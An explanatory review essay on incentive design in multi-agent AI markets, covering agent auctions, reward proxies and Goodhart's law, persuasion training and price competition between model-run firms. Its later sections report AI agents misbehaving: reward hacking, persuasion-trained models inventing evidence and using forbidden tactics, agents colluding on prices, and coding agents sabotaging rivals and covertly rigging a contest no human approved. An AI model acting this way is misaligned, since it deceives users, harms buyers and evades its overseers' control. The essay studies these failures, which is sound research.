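In an artificial translation market, agents needed competitors for trading to work. Each agent translated between two languages, and a finished job earned 1 dollar. Translating French directly into English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost 2 cents. With one agent per language pair, many agents had no rivals when they bought a text, so they offered almost nothing for it. The sellers couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt, which left more agents without rivals, until the market collapsed. With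 two agents per pair, two of the four bidding methods kept the market going, and with four agents per pair, all of them did.

A second-price auction could keep the sellers in business, but the operator would have to subsidize each sale by up to 88 cents. The market designer has to choose between honest bids and a balanced budget, the same choice that Green and Laffont identified for group decisions.

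Gemp and colleagues then compared markets of small Gemini models with single agents. In the News Market, agents search four separate collections of invented documents, and another agent writes the answer. In HotpotQA, the answer depends on two of ten paragraphs, and each of ten agents can see only one paragraph.

| | Market of small models | One small model | One large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market, success | 73.4% | 48.4% | 78.8% |
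| News Market, cost per task | 0.102 cents | 0.035 cents | 1.060 cents |
| HotpotQA, success | 85.0% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| HotpotQA, cost per task | 0.344 cents | 0.042 cents | 1.677 cents |

The market was worth its cost on news but not on HotpotQA, where it cost eight times as much as a single small model for the same accuracy. Results also depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, success fell to 40.0% on news and 58.0% on HotpotQA, well below a single small model. PPO compared each profit with the agent's past average. As competition reduced profits, even winning bids began to fall below that average, so the agents learned to bid too little.

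Agents working on olympiad mathematics problems bid for the right to check, improve or submit a solution. This market solved 74.8% of the problems. A single attempt solved 69.2%, and a language model that decided when to make improvements solved 72.6% at a similar cost.

### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, took over more of Baum's design, including bankruptcy and offspring. Their agents all use the same unchanging language model and differ only in their prompts. One prompt tells an agent when to wake up and bid, and another tells it how to act. The highest bidder acts, and wealth changes as follows:

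winner's wealth = old wealth − its bid + any reward
previous winner's wealth = old wealth + the new winner's bid

Each agent keeps the same bid for life. A new agent slightly outbids all its rivals in the first auction it joins, so it gets at least one chance to act. All agents pay regular rent, and the system removes any agent whose wealth falls below zero. It replaces them with altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones.

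No agent has to calculate what a state is worth. An agent that bids more than it earns goes bankrupt, and one that bids too little soon faces newcomers that bid slightly more. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the state's true value if the same situations keep recurring, payoffs stay stable and good newcomers keep appearing. They also let the models choose their own bids, but fixed bids worked better.

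The experiments covered five tasks. Lower scores are better for the last two.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for a single agent | Not stated |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 45.0% for a single agent, 50.0% for agents that debate | 20 questions |
| Scientific research | 20.0% at best, 8.5% on average | 5.0% at best, 1.8% on average for a self-improving single agent | 20 questions |
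| Fitting computations to an AI chip (energy × delay) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a single agent, 80.2 for a specialised optimiser | 24 computations |
| Moving data between clouds (cost) | 673, average of three attempts | 930 for an evolving coding agent | One problem |

The headline result on MATH comes from the best run, in which weak agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0% and overtook a single agent using the same Llama model, which scored 51.9%. The average run reached 43.9%, 8 points below the single agent but still nearly triple the agents' initial score. The agents were at a disadvantage because each could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. The single agent's score is a published figure from elsewhere, so the conditions may also have differed.

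The research results are based on very few questions. In finance, the 60% score is 12 correct answers out of 20, compared with 9 for the single agent, and the average across runs was only 52.5%. In science, the best result was four correct answers, compared with one. Qi and colleagues chose that result from several versions of the population they tested during training, which favours a version that scored well by luck.

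They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the auction, the average finance score fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, a difference of less than one question. The score fell to 33.5% without the offspring of rich agents and to 26.0% without the corrected versions of failed ones. Breeding better prompts therefore seems to have mattered more than auctioning the right to act. Gemp and colleagues object that the agents in this system aren't really economic actors, because they don't adjust their behaviour to earn more. Agents with fixed bids can't underbid on purpose, which removes one incentive problem but leaves it untested.

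An agent that can do everything won't necessarily take over. When Qi and colleagues added an agent that could use all the financial tools, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents.

### Can an agent price its own work?

The agents in these markets either had many tries to find a good price, or kept one price and went bankrupt if it was bad. But an agent facing a new task has to estimate its chance of success and its costs in advance.

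Suppose a cheap agent costs 1 and can solve 60% of tasks, an expensive one costs 5 and can solve 90%, and a solution is worth 20. Always hiring the expensive agent nets 13 per task on average. If each agent knew exactly which tasks it could solve, and one agent's ability to solve a task were independent of the other's, the buyer could hire the cheap agent for the tasks it can solve and the expensive one for the tasks only it can solve, raising the average to 16.8. A market can make this gain only if agents know more about their own abilities than a central planner does.

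In *MarketBench* (2026), Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to predict how they would do on 93 programming tasks. The models' success rates were between 75% and 81%, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Only two models, both versions of Claude, made better predictions than they would have by giving their average success rate for every task. Most of the six models also badly underestimated how many tokens they would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview expected to use about 1,800 tokens on a typical task and used about 56,000.

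Such errors lead directly to bad bids. In a simulated auction, the buyer pays for a success and charges a penalty of 2 dollars for a failure. An agent that succeeds with probability p breaks even at a price of

(token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both succeeded 80.6% of the time, so each should have bid about 48 cents, ignoring token costs. At its average stated confidence of 63.2%, GPT-5.2 would bid $1.16. Since the buyer never paid more than $1, it won only 5.4% of the auctions and earned less than a cent per task. If it had predicted perfectly which tasks it could solve, it would have earned 38.5 cents per task. Gemini, at 92.9% confidence, would bid only 15 cents, and it won 84.6% of the auctions.

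Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model its past success rate. The models' average predicted success rate rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but their profits in the auction hardly changed. A model's past success rate doesn't identify which tasks it will fail.

They also let the models compete for 50 real programming tasks. The market solved 29, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone. In a follow-up, a central language model assigned tasks to the same six workers, which solved 27, while a rerun of the market solved 23. The two market runs differed by six tasks, more than either differed from the central assignment, so the experiment can't show which method is better. Newer models may also judge themselves more accurately.

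### Demski's objection

Demski argues that local payments can't replace an understanding of who contributed what. An agent that learns to predict can tell from the outcome how to adjust, for example when it forecasts rain and the day stays dry. But an agent that learns to act may earn 60 points without knowing which of its actions earned them, or what a different action would have earned. It therefore needs a model that estimates how good each situation is. An action is good if it raises this estimate.

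The agents that get paid must also be unable to influence the model. Otherwise they can earn more by distorting its estimates than by doing useful work, as the parasites did under the bucket brigade. Demski presents this as a conjecture and isn't happy with it, because a model completely shielded from practical concerns has no way to determine what is worth predicting or how much computing power to use on it.

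He also discusses two apparent exceptions. *Policy-gradient* methods credit every earlier action with each reward and rely on many repetitions to average out the errors. Evolution needs no model either, since genomes leave more or fewer descendants. But policy gradients seem to need similar situations to recur many times, and artificial evolution needs someone to decide what counts as success.

Economy of Minds resembles evolution in that it has no explicit model of who contributed, and its main theorem assumes recurring situations and stable payoffs. Its agents' prompts improve because an outside score, from a source such as an answer key or a hardware simulator, determines how much money enters the economy. A job that comes up only once would not produce the series of bankruptcies needed to correct the prices.

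The outside reward protects the last payment in the chain. Agents can't create money by trading among themselves, so a group of useless agents must eventually run out of money. Qi and colleagues prove this for groups that lose money when trading with everyone else. They also note that a cartel can survive, and may even become a monopoly, if it earns enough from outside.

Payments earlier in the chain depend on bids, which are estimates by agents with money at stake. If buyers compete, an agent that bids too much loses money and one that bids too little loses the auction, so the estimates can be fairly accurate without being shielded. In the translation market, agents without rivals profited by valuing their suppliers' work at almost nothing. Demski fears this kind of corruption, though here the buyer cheats instead of the seller.

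Designers of the newer systems have added some of the protection he calls for. Economy of Minds sets its agents' bids by a fixed rule. In the News Market and HotpotQA, a separate language model rates from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be at the next step, and the agents base their bids on these ratings. This model belongs to none of the bidders and earns nothing from the trades. On HotpotQA, it accounts for more than nine tenths of the market's cost. In the News Market, it is also instructed that the agent that writes the answer must wait until the others have found the facts. Much of the success may therefore be due to a central planner. Dropping the auction and giving each step to the agent with the highest rating would help test this.

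Such a model still reads what the agents write. Suppose a dishonest reviewer buys the coder's program for 81, adds the false note "all tests passed" and sells it for 95 to a tester that would otherwise have paid 80. The reviewer gains 14, but the program is no better than before, so the tester bears the loss when the customer pays less than expected. Later testers can learn from such losses to ignore the note, but the reviewer keeps its profit in the meantime. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

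## What goes wrong when the reward is only a proxy?

If the final payment in a chain of trades rewards the wrong thing, the agents pass that error back along the chain as efficiently as they would pass back a correct reward. Difference rewards are no safer. They depend on G, but for most real work nobody can write G down, so designers reward a proxy instead.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once a government relies on them to steer the economy. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four ways a rewarded measure can fail:

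- The measure is noisy. Suppose an agent's score is its quality plus luck, and both vary equally, along bell curves. An agent that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, only 10 points better than the rest.
- The measure leaves out something that matters only at extremes. Faster delivery robots are better until they start dropping parcels.
- Conditions change suddenly. More load on a server means more finished jobs until the server crashes.
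- The designer has mistaken what causes what. Careful reviewers write long reports, but a reward for length produces padding.

The shortcut that prompt optimisation taught Muse was also a mistake about causes, since a high value didn't make an option dangerous.

### Paying by the ticket

In 1991, Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom studied an agent with several tasks, only some of which its principal can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a weaker reward may work better than the strongest one available. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this result to AI.

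Suppose a support agent answers *a* tickets an hour. The average answer is worth 6 − *a*/2 to the customer, since answering more tickets leaves less time for each. The firm can count the tickets but can't measure what the answers are worth. With no reward, the agent answers four tickets an hour, and it loses (*a* − 4)²/4 points if it works at a different pace. If the firm gives it *p* points per ticket, it maximises *pa* − (*a* − 4)²/4 by answering 4 + 2*p* tickets an hour.

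| Points per ticket | Tickets per hour | Worth of each answer | Total worth to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The best reward is one point per ticket. As the firm raises the reward further, the ticket count keeps rising while the service gets worse. If the agent's usual pace were already six, any reward for tickets would do harm. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers, who may teach better on a fixed salary than on pay tied to test scores, because such pay encourages them to drill for the test.

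Strong incentives would work if the firm could measure and reward the total value of the answers. Weak incentives work only if the agent does some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. An agent that cared only about points would have no reason to answer well, or at all, once the firm stopped awarding them for tickets.

### Gaps in the contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers can't write a reward that covers everything, for the same reasons that people can't write complete contracts. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars looks complete, but the two sides don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People fail to think of every event, or decide that listing them all would cost too much. They also leave out terms that no court could check, and sometimes leave a gap on purpose, planning to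 settle it when they know more.

AI designers face similar limits. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent circled a few targets to collect points and never finished the race. Designers can change the reward once they have seen this happen, but they can't write a rule for a situation they haven't imagined, and current methods can't measure or teach some of the things that people value.

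People have institutions and habits that cover what a reward leaves out. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward for each box, and someone then puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. A human worker paid per box would walk around it, because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other people might hear about it, and that she would feel bad.

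The right rule also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, a broken vase may not matter, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose agents that predict which actions a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a penalty, instead of having designers program in a fixed list of norms.

Language models can now often make such predictions, but the penalty is harder to supply. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of forbidden tactics and trained them to persuade. The models used the forbidden tactics even though their written reasoning showed they knew which ones were off limits.

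Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest a broader reward. The reward for an agent that tags photos on a social network could depend on the network's growth, advertising revenue and bad publicity, which would give the agent a reason to avoid offensive tags. Like a team reward, this has the drawback that one agent's tags barely affect the company's revenue. The company's profit is also a proxy, because it leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor advertisers.

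### Does more evaluation help?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to prove that such distortions are inevitable. In their model, a piece of work has N aspects of quality, and an evaluator checks only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort between the aspects. An effort of eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The principal wants to maximise the sum of wᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where wᵢ is the importance of aspect i. The agent uses different weights:

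λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for an aspect that the evaluator checks
(1 − λ)wᵢ for any other aspect

Here rᵢ is the evaluator's reward for the aspect, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluator instead of the principal's real wishes.

The main proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into an unchecked aspect than the principal would like. If the agent's plan and the ideal plan both give every aspect some effort, the agent puts in less than the principal would like, and the principal loses value. The agent discounts the unchecked aspects more heavily than the checked ones, and because its budget is fixed, it shifts effort from the unchecked aspects to the checked ones.

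For example, suppose a coding agent has 90 minutes to divide among a program's speed, security and readability, which matter equally. The quality of each is the square root of the minutes spent on it. If λ is 1/2 and every weight and reward is 1, a checked aspect counts twice as much to the agent as an unchecked one.

| Aspects checked | Minutes on speed | Minutes on security | Minutes on readability | Value, compared with the best |
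|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Speed | 60 | 15 | 15 | 94% |
| Speed and security | 40 | 40 | 10 | 96% |
| All three | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Adding a second check slightly reduces the total loss, but it shifts the neglect to readability, which gets 10 minutes instead of 15. Checking everything removes the distortion here because the evaluator's weights match the principal's.

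The first row of the table shows a weakness in the model. The agent uses its whole budget regardless of what it earns, so it doesn't need evaluation to motivate it, and evaluating nothing gives as good a result as evaluating everything. If the program had 99 equally important aspects, each additional aspect the evaluator checked would make the result worse up to the 33rd, and better after that.

This matters for Wang and Huang's second result, about agents with many tools. Each tool gives the evaluator something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 4 tools create 10 things to check, 20 create 210, and 100 create 5,050. An evaluator that adds two checks per tool covers 80%, 19% and 4% of these, respectively. Wang and Huang conclude that *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well without doing what its principal wants, must get steadily worse.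 The fall in coverage is plausible, but a growing loss doesn't follow from it. In the 99-aspect program, for example, an evaluator with a single check does less damage than one with 33.

They also propose an index, the agent's weight divided by the principal's, to predict which aspects will get too much effort. An aspect can get too much effort even when its index is below 1, which should mean too little. Suppose a program has two equally important aspects and the evaluator gives a reward of 0.8 for one of them. The index for that aspect is 0.9, yet the agent gives it 76% of its effort instead of half, because the other aspect's weight has fallen further.

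The proof also assumes an evaluator that checks some aspects and ignores others. Even a single score would lead the coding agent to the ideal split if it equaled the sum of all three qualities. The proposition is a sound version of Holmström and Milgrom's result for evaluators that leave something out. Wang and Huang report no experiments measuring how large the distortion is in practice.

### What other agents add

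A reward that works for one agent can fail because of what other agents do. Manheim describes five such failures, which all arise because an agent's model of the other agents is simpler than the agents themselves.

In *accidental steering*, several agents together push a system into a state that none of them expected. Two booksellers on Amazon once let simple programs set the price of a biology textbook. One program set its price just below its rival's, and the other about 27% above, so the price rose by about 27% each round until it reached tens of millions of dollars. Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price.

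A *coordination failure* is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. Scientists benefit from each other's discoveries but compete for the same grants. If ten laboratories each spend $12,000 of staff time applying for a single $100,000 grant, science as a whole is $20,000 worse off.

*Adversarial misalignment* occurs when one agent exploits another's known habits. A trader can buy shares quickly to push up the price, wait for trend-following programs to buy too, and then sell to them at the higher price. The trades are real, but the programs misread the reason for them.

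With *input spoofing and filtering*, an agent plants false evidence or hides true evidence. A seller can post fake reviews or discourage unhappy customers from reviewing. A rating system that learns from the resulting reviews will then recommend the wrong products.

Finally, *goal co-option* means tampering with the system that another agent runs on or learns from. Manheim cites an attack that badly damaged a classifier by changing a small number of labels in its training data. For example, a thief might relabel some fraudulent payments as honest so that a bank's program learns to let similar ones through.

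If a designer gives all the agents a single goal, they have no motive to cheat each other, though outsiders may still attack them. Accidental steering and coordination failures can still happen in a designed economy because they don't depend on bad intentions. In an open market, agents also have owners who may profit from deception.

### Moloch's Bargain

Sellers in a market are paid for winning customers over, which is a proxy for serving them well. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest when they learn from an audience's choices. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. The experiment covered sales, elections and social media:

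1. A model reads a real product description, candidate's biography or news article and writes competing sales pitches, campaign statements or posts. Its instructions tell it to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but with different life stories, comment on two messages and choose one.
3. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the researchers train the model to reproduce the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other. In *text feedback*, they also train it to predict the audience's comments.

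El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 items for each task and tested them on 1,024 others. They then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Harm | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: messages with the harm | Llama: win rate | Llama: messages with the harm |
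|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populism | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

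Harm increased in nine of the ten cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Rejection fine-tuning had similar effects, but the resulting models were chosen slightly less often on average.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure is the number of percentage points by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50% after rejection fine-tuning. The deception figure comes from text feedback, and it reflects a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 out of 1,024. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's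 increase in disinformation. The social media figures do belong together, and they are the most striking, since Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, although Llama's fell.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasion carries over to humans. The experiment didn't test whether people would still prefer a false pitch if they could check it, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications.

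When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the win rates held up but some of the harms didn't. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, while election disinformation stayed the same and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The rise in populism is the most reliable finding because it occurred with both models, both training methods and both audiences. It is also the most debatable harm, because voters may sincerely hold such views. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so the extra training itself may have caused part of the change.

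### Persuading a jury

The closest independent evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who used a different task. A model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and receives a fixed list of evidence. After each of three rounds, a simulated juror reports how likely a conviction seems, and the model's reward is the total change in that number. The fixed list makes invented evidence easier to catch than in an open-ended sales pitch.

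Training a small Qwen model raised the average change in a sceptical juror's estimate, which began at 10%, from 0.49 to 0.86. The model also went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they sold houses or gave nutrition advice, which they had not practised.

The prosecutor has no rival, so a reward for persuasion is enough to cause this kind of failure, even without competition between agents. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to choose such a reward.

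Wei and colleagues then looked at which tactics were associated with the largest changes in belief. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror ranked near the top, but so did honest tactics such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. Not all of the invention was deliberate, because training also made the models worse at recognising their own false claims.

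Lying doesn't always help the agent that lies, either. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), where agents bid against each other for work, agents lied more often when explicitly allowed to deceive, but they weren't more successful. One group of strong models won 80% of multi-round contests when the instructions didn't mention deception and only 66% when they allowed it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports large differences between models in how readily customer-service agents lie when they have an incentive to.

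### Better measures and less pressure

An optimist could reply that these particular rewards were bad, and that designers should measure more of what they want, combine several measures, or optimise less hard. Some evidence supports each remedy.

Wei and colleagues tried the first by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic the model used. A prosecutor that moved the juror by 0.5 with two such tactics would receive −0.1. The penalty cut the number of forbidden tactics by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter during training. The best results came from first training the models on 614 honest conversations written by a stronger model. Forbidden tactics then fell by 72% and persuasiveness rose by 31% for the smaller model, compared with 61% and 49% for the larger.

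The penalty was itself a proxy. It counted each tactic once per trial, so six invented claims drew the same penalty as one. It reduced pressure on the juror more than distortions of the facts. The same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so a prosecutor could have improved its score partly by hiding its tactics better. Training the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

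Using several measures helps when their errors are independent. If scores are half luck, as in the earlier example, an agent that scores 20 points above average is really only 10 points better. If the 20-point lead is instead an average of four separate scores, the agent is really 16 points better. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the measures share. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models tend to make similar mistakes.

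There is also support for limiting how hard an agent optimises a proxy. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against an imperfect reward model and found that quality, as judged by a better reward model, rose and then fell. Stopping early would have kept most of the gain. Another method is the *quantilizer*, an agent that chooses at random from its highest-scoring options. Suppose one of 1,000 plans gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will always choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 100 will choose it 1% of the time. The protection is much weaker if half of the top 100 exploit the flaw.

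Manheim accepts that such limits can stop an agent from accidentally exploiting others or overdoing its own task. But they don't protect it from agents that exploit it, or prevent failures of the whole system. The booksellers' programs only multiplied prices, without searching for the best one.

In an open market, an owner who limits an agent's optimisation may also lose customers to one who doesn't, while the customers bear much of the harm from a false claim. A supplier of models can restrict all its clients at once. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election data for safety reasons, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

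## What happens when language-model agents compete for profit in one market?

The sellers in *Moloch's Bargain* competed only through what they wrote. Most sellers also set prices, and the textbook prediction is that competition keeps those prices low. In the Bertrand model, several sellers pay the same wholesale price for identical goods, and buyers buy from the cheapest. A seller that charges more than its costs loses its customers to a rival that charges a cent less, so the price falls until it barely covers costs.

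In some experiments, language-model agents told to maximise profit kept prices high together, while in others they cut prices until most of them were bankrupt.

### Prices held too high

Suppose the wholesale price is 10 dollars and nine buyers value the product at 11, 12 and so on up to 19 dollars. If sellers charge 10, everyone buys, and the buyers gain 45 dollars in total. If the sellers instead set a price together to maximize their combined profit, they charge 15. Five buyers pay it, the sellers make a profit of 25 dollars and the buyers gain 10. G, measured as the total gains of buyers and sellers, falls from 45 to 35 because four buyers who value the product above its wholesale price no longer buy it.

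Sellers can arrive at a price of 15 in two ways. In *agreed collusion*, they communicate and settle on a price. In *tacit collusion*, they never communicate, but each expects that cutting its price would start a price war, so none does. Competition law in most countries forbids such agreements but generally allows a seller to watch its rivals' prices and match them.

Tacit collusion is harder with more sellers. Three sellers that share the profit of 25 get 8.33 each per round. One that charges 14.99 takes nearly all of the 25, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10 for good, it earns nothing afterwards. Two rounds of lost profit wipe out its gain. With eight sellers, each share is only 3.13, and it takes seven rounds. More generally, if π is the total profit, n the number of sellers and δ the probability of another round, keeping the price high pays when

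π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers therefore need at least a 67% chance that the game will continue after each round, and eight need 87.5%.

As Karten, Crow and Jin recount in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that pricing programs using Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error, kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that the design of the learning algorithm alone could determine whether prices ended up near the competitive level or near a monopolist's. Karten and colleagues report that leading language models have since formed de facto price cartels and exploited monopolies in Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs test in which models run competing simulated businesses.

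Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale prices played Bertrand's game, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using the public list of offers.

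The evidence of agreed collusion is strong because the agents wrote the agreement down. The evidence of tacit collusion is weaker because sellers can post identical prices for other reasons. Perfect competition would push all their prices down to cost, and copies of one model with the same costs might choose the same price without trying to avoid a price war. The price level would distinguish these cases, but Anthropic doesn't report it. If the agents did tacitly keep prices well above cost, a ban on private messages would not protect buyers.

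The sellers' agents all served their owners faithfully, and the buyers paid for it.

### Sabotage in a separate test

The same Anthropic study is also known for reporting sabotage between agents, which happened in a programming test, not in the pricing game. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, on a shared machine. At first, none of them knew about the others. Within the four hours allowed, they concluded that someone was obstructing them, and many fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their code as another agent's.

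Each agent had a goal that the others' success would defeat, as in an open market, though no prices were involved. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs per model, most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never ended, whereas 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of the Mythos agents had first locked the others out and later restored their access.

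In several runs, Mythos 5 agents designed their own contest to decide whose version performed best. The agent writing in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result, which ended the conflict, but two of the three users didn't get the program they had asked for, and no human had agreed to the contest.

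### Prices driven too low

Karten and colleagues at Princeton University found the opposite problem. In their simulation *The Crash*, five firms sell one product for 365 days. Each day, every firm sets a price and decides how much stock to buy. An average of 30 customers arrive, look at the prices of a few randomly chosen firms, and buy from the cheapest. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit of stock, $2 a day in overheads, and a 5% tax on its cash. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently.

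The tax makes survival difficult. If the firms share the customers equally and each customer buys one unit, each firm sells six units a day and covers its overheads at a price of about $1.33. At $2, it makes $4 a day before tax. But if the tax is charged daily, as the published formula implies, the firm's cash shrinks towards $80, the level at which the tax equals its daily earnings. A firm that sold nothing would be bankrupt after about 51 days.

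In the basic version, all five firms run on the same model, and each customer compares three of them. Karten and colleagues ran this market three times with each model.

| Model | Bankrupt firms | Final price, relative to unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Thirteen of the 15 went bankrupt, leaving two survivors across three markets, so at least one market ended with no seller. A firm that outlasted its rivals then raised its price to more than three times the unit cost. Customers therefore got low prices only during the price war.

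Sonnet's firms all survived without help, but their price of $1.94 was well above the $1.33 that would have covered their overheads. Customers who compare three identical products should be able to force the price down, so Sonnet may have avoided the crash through mild tacit collusion.

### Why wider price comparison made things worse

In *The Crash*, letting buyers compare more prices led to more bankruptcies, although economists usually expect it to make markets work better. AI shopping agents should make such comparison almost effortless. The way the 30 daily customers would be split among the five firms if each charged a different price shows why more firms went bankrupt.

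| Firm | Customers see 1 firm | Customers see 3 firms | Customers see all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A price cut attracts nobody when customers see only one firm, but when they see all five, the cheapest firm takes every sale and the others lose money each day until they cut their prices too or go bankrupt.

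Karten and colleagues tried to prevent the crash by giving some firms a different prompt. A firm with this prompt, called a *Stabilizing Firm*, must never sell below its unit cost including overheads, must hold its price when competitors cut theirs, and should buy only as much stock as it expects to sell. It also reviews its own most successful days.

| Firms each customer sees | Stabilizing Firms | Gemini 3 Flash bankruptcies | GPT 5.4 bankruptcies | Sonnet 4.6 bankruptcies |
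|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | None | 87% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | Over 80% | Over 80% | Not stated |
| 5 | All 5 | Over 65% | Over 65% | Over 65% |

With Gemini and customers who saw three firms, giving all five firms the prompt cut bankruptcies to 7%. With GPT, having three Stabilizing Firms seems to have raised bankruptcies from 67% to over 80%, though with three runs this could be chance.

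When customers saw all five firms, most firms failed even though each had been told to hold its price. A firm that charges $1.60 while another charges $1.50 sells nothing, and fixed costs and taxes then use up its cash. To survive together, the firms would need to charge exactly the same price, as the sellers in Anthropic's game did.

### A trained price anchor

As the next remedy, Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, with reinforcement learning to make successful pricing decisions more frequent. In the first training markets, all five firms were Stabilizing Firms. As more firms survived, the researchers replaced some of the Stabilizing Firms with ordinary competitors run by a fixed copy of the original model.

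The survival rate in the market rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. The ordinary firms' survival rate also rose, from zero to 68%. If a trained firm doesn't join a price war, its rivals have less reason to keep cutting prices.

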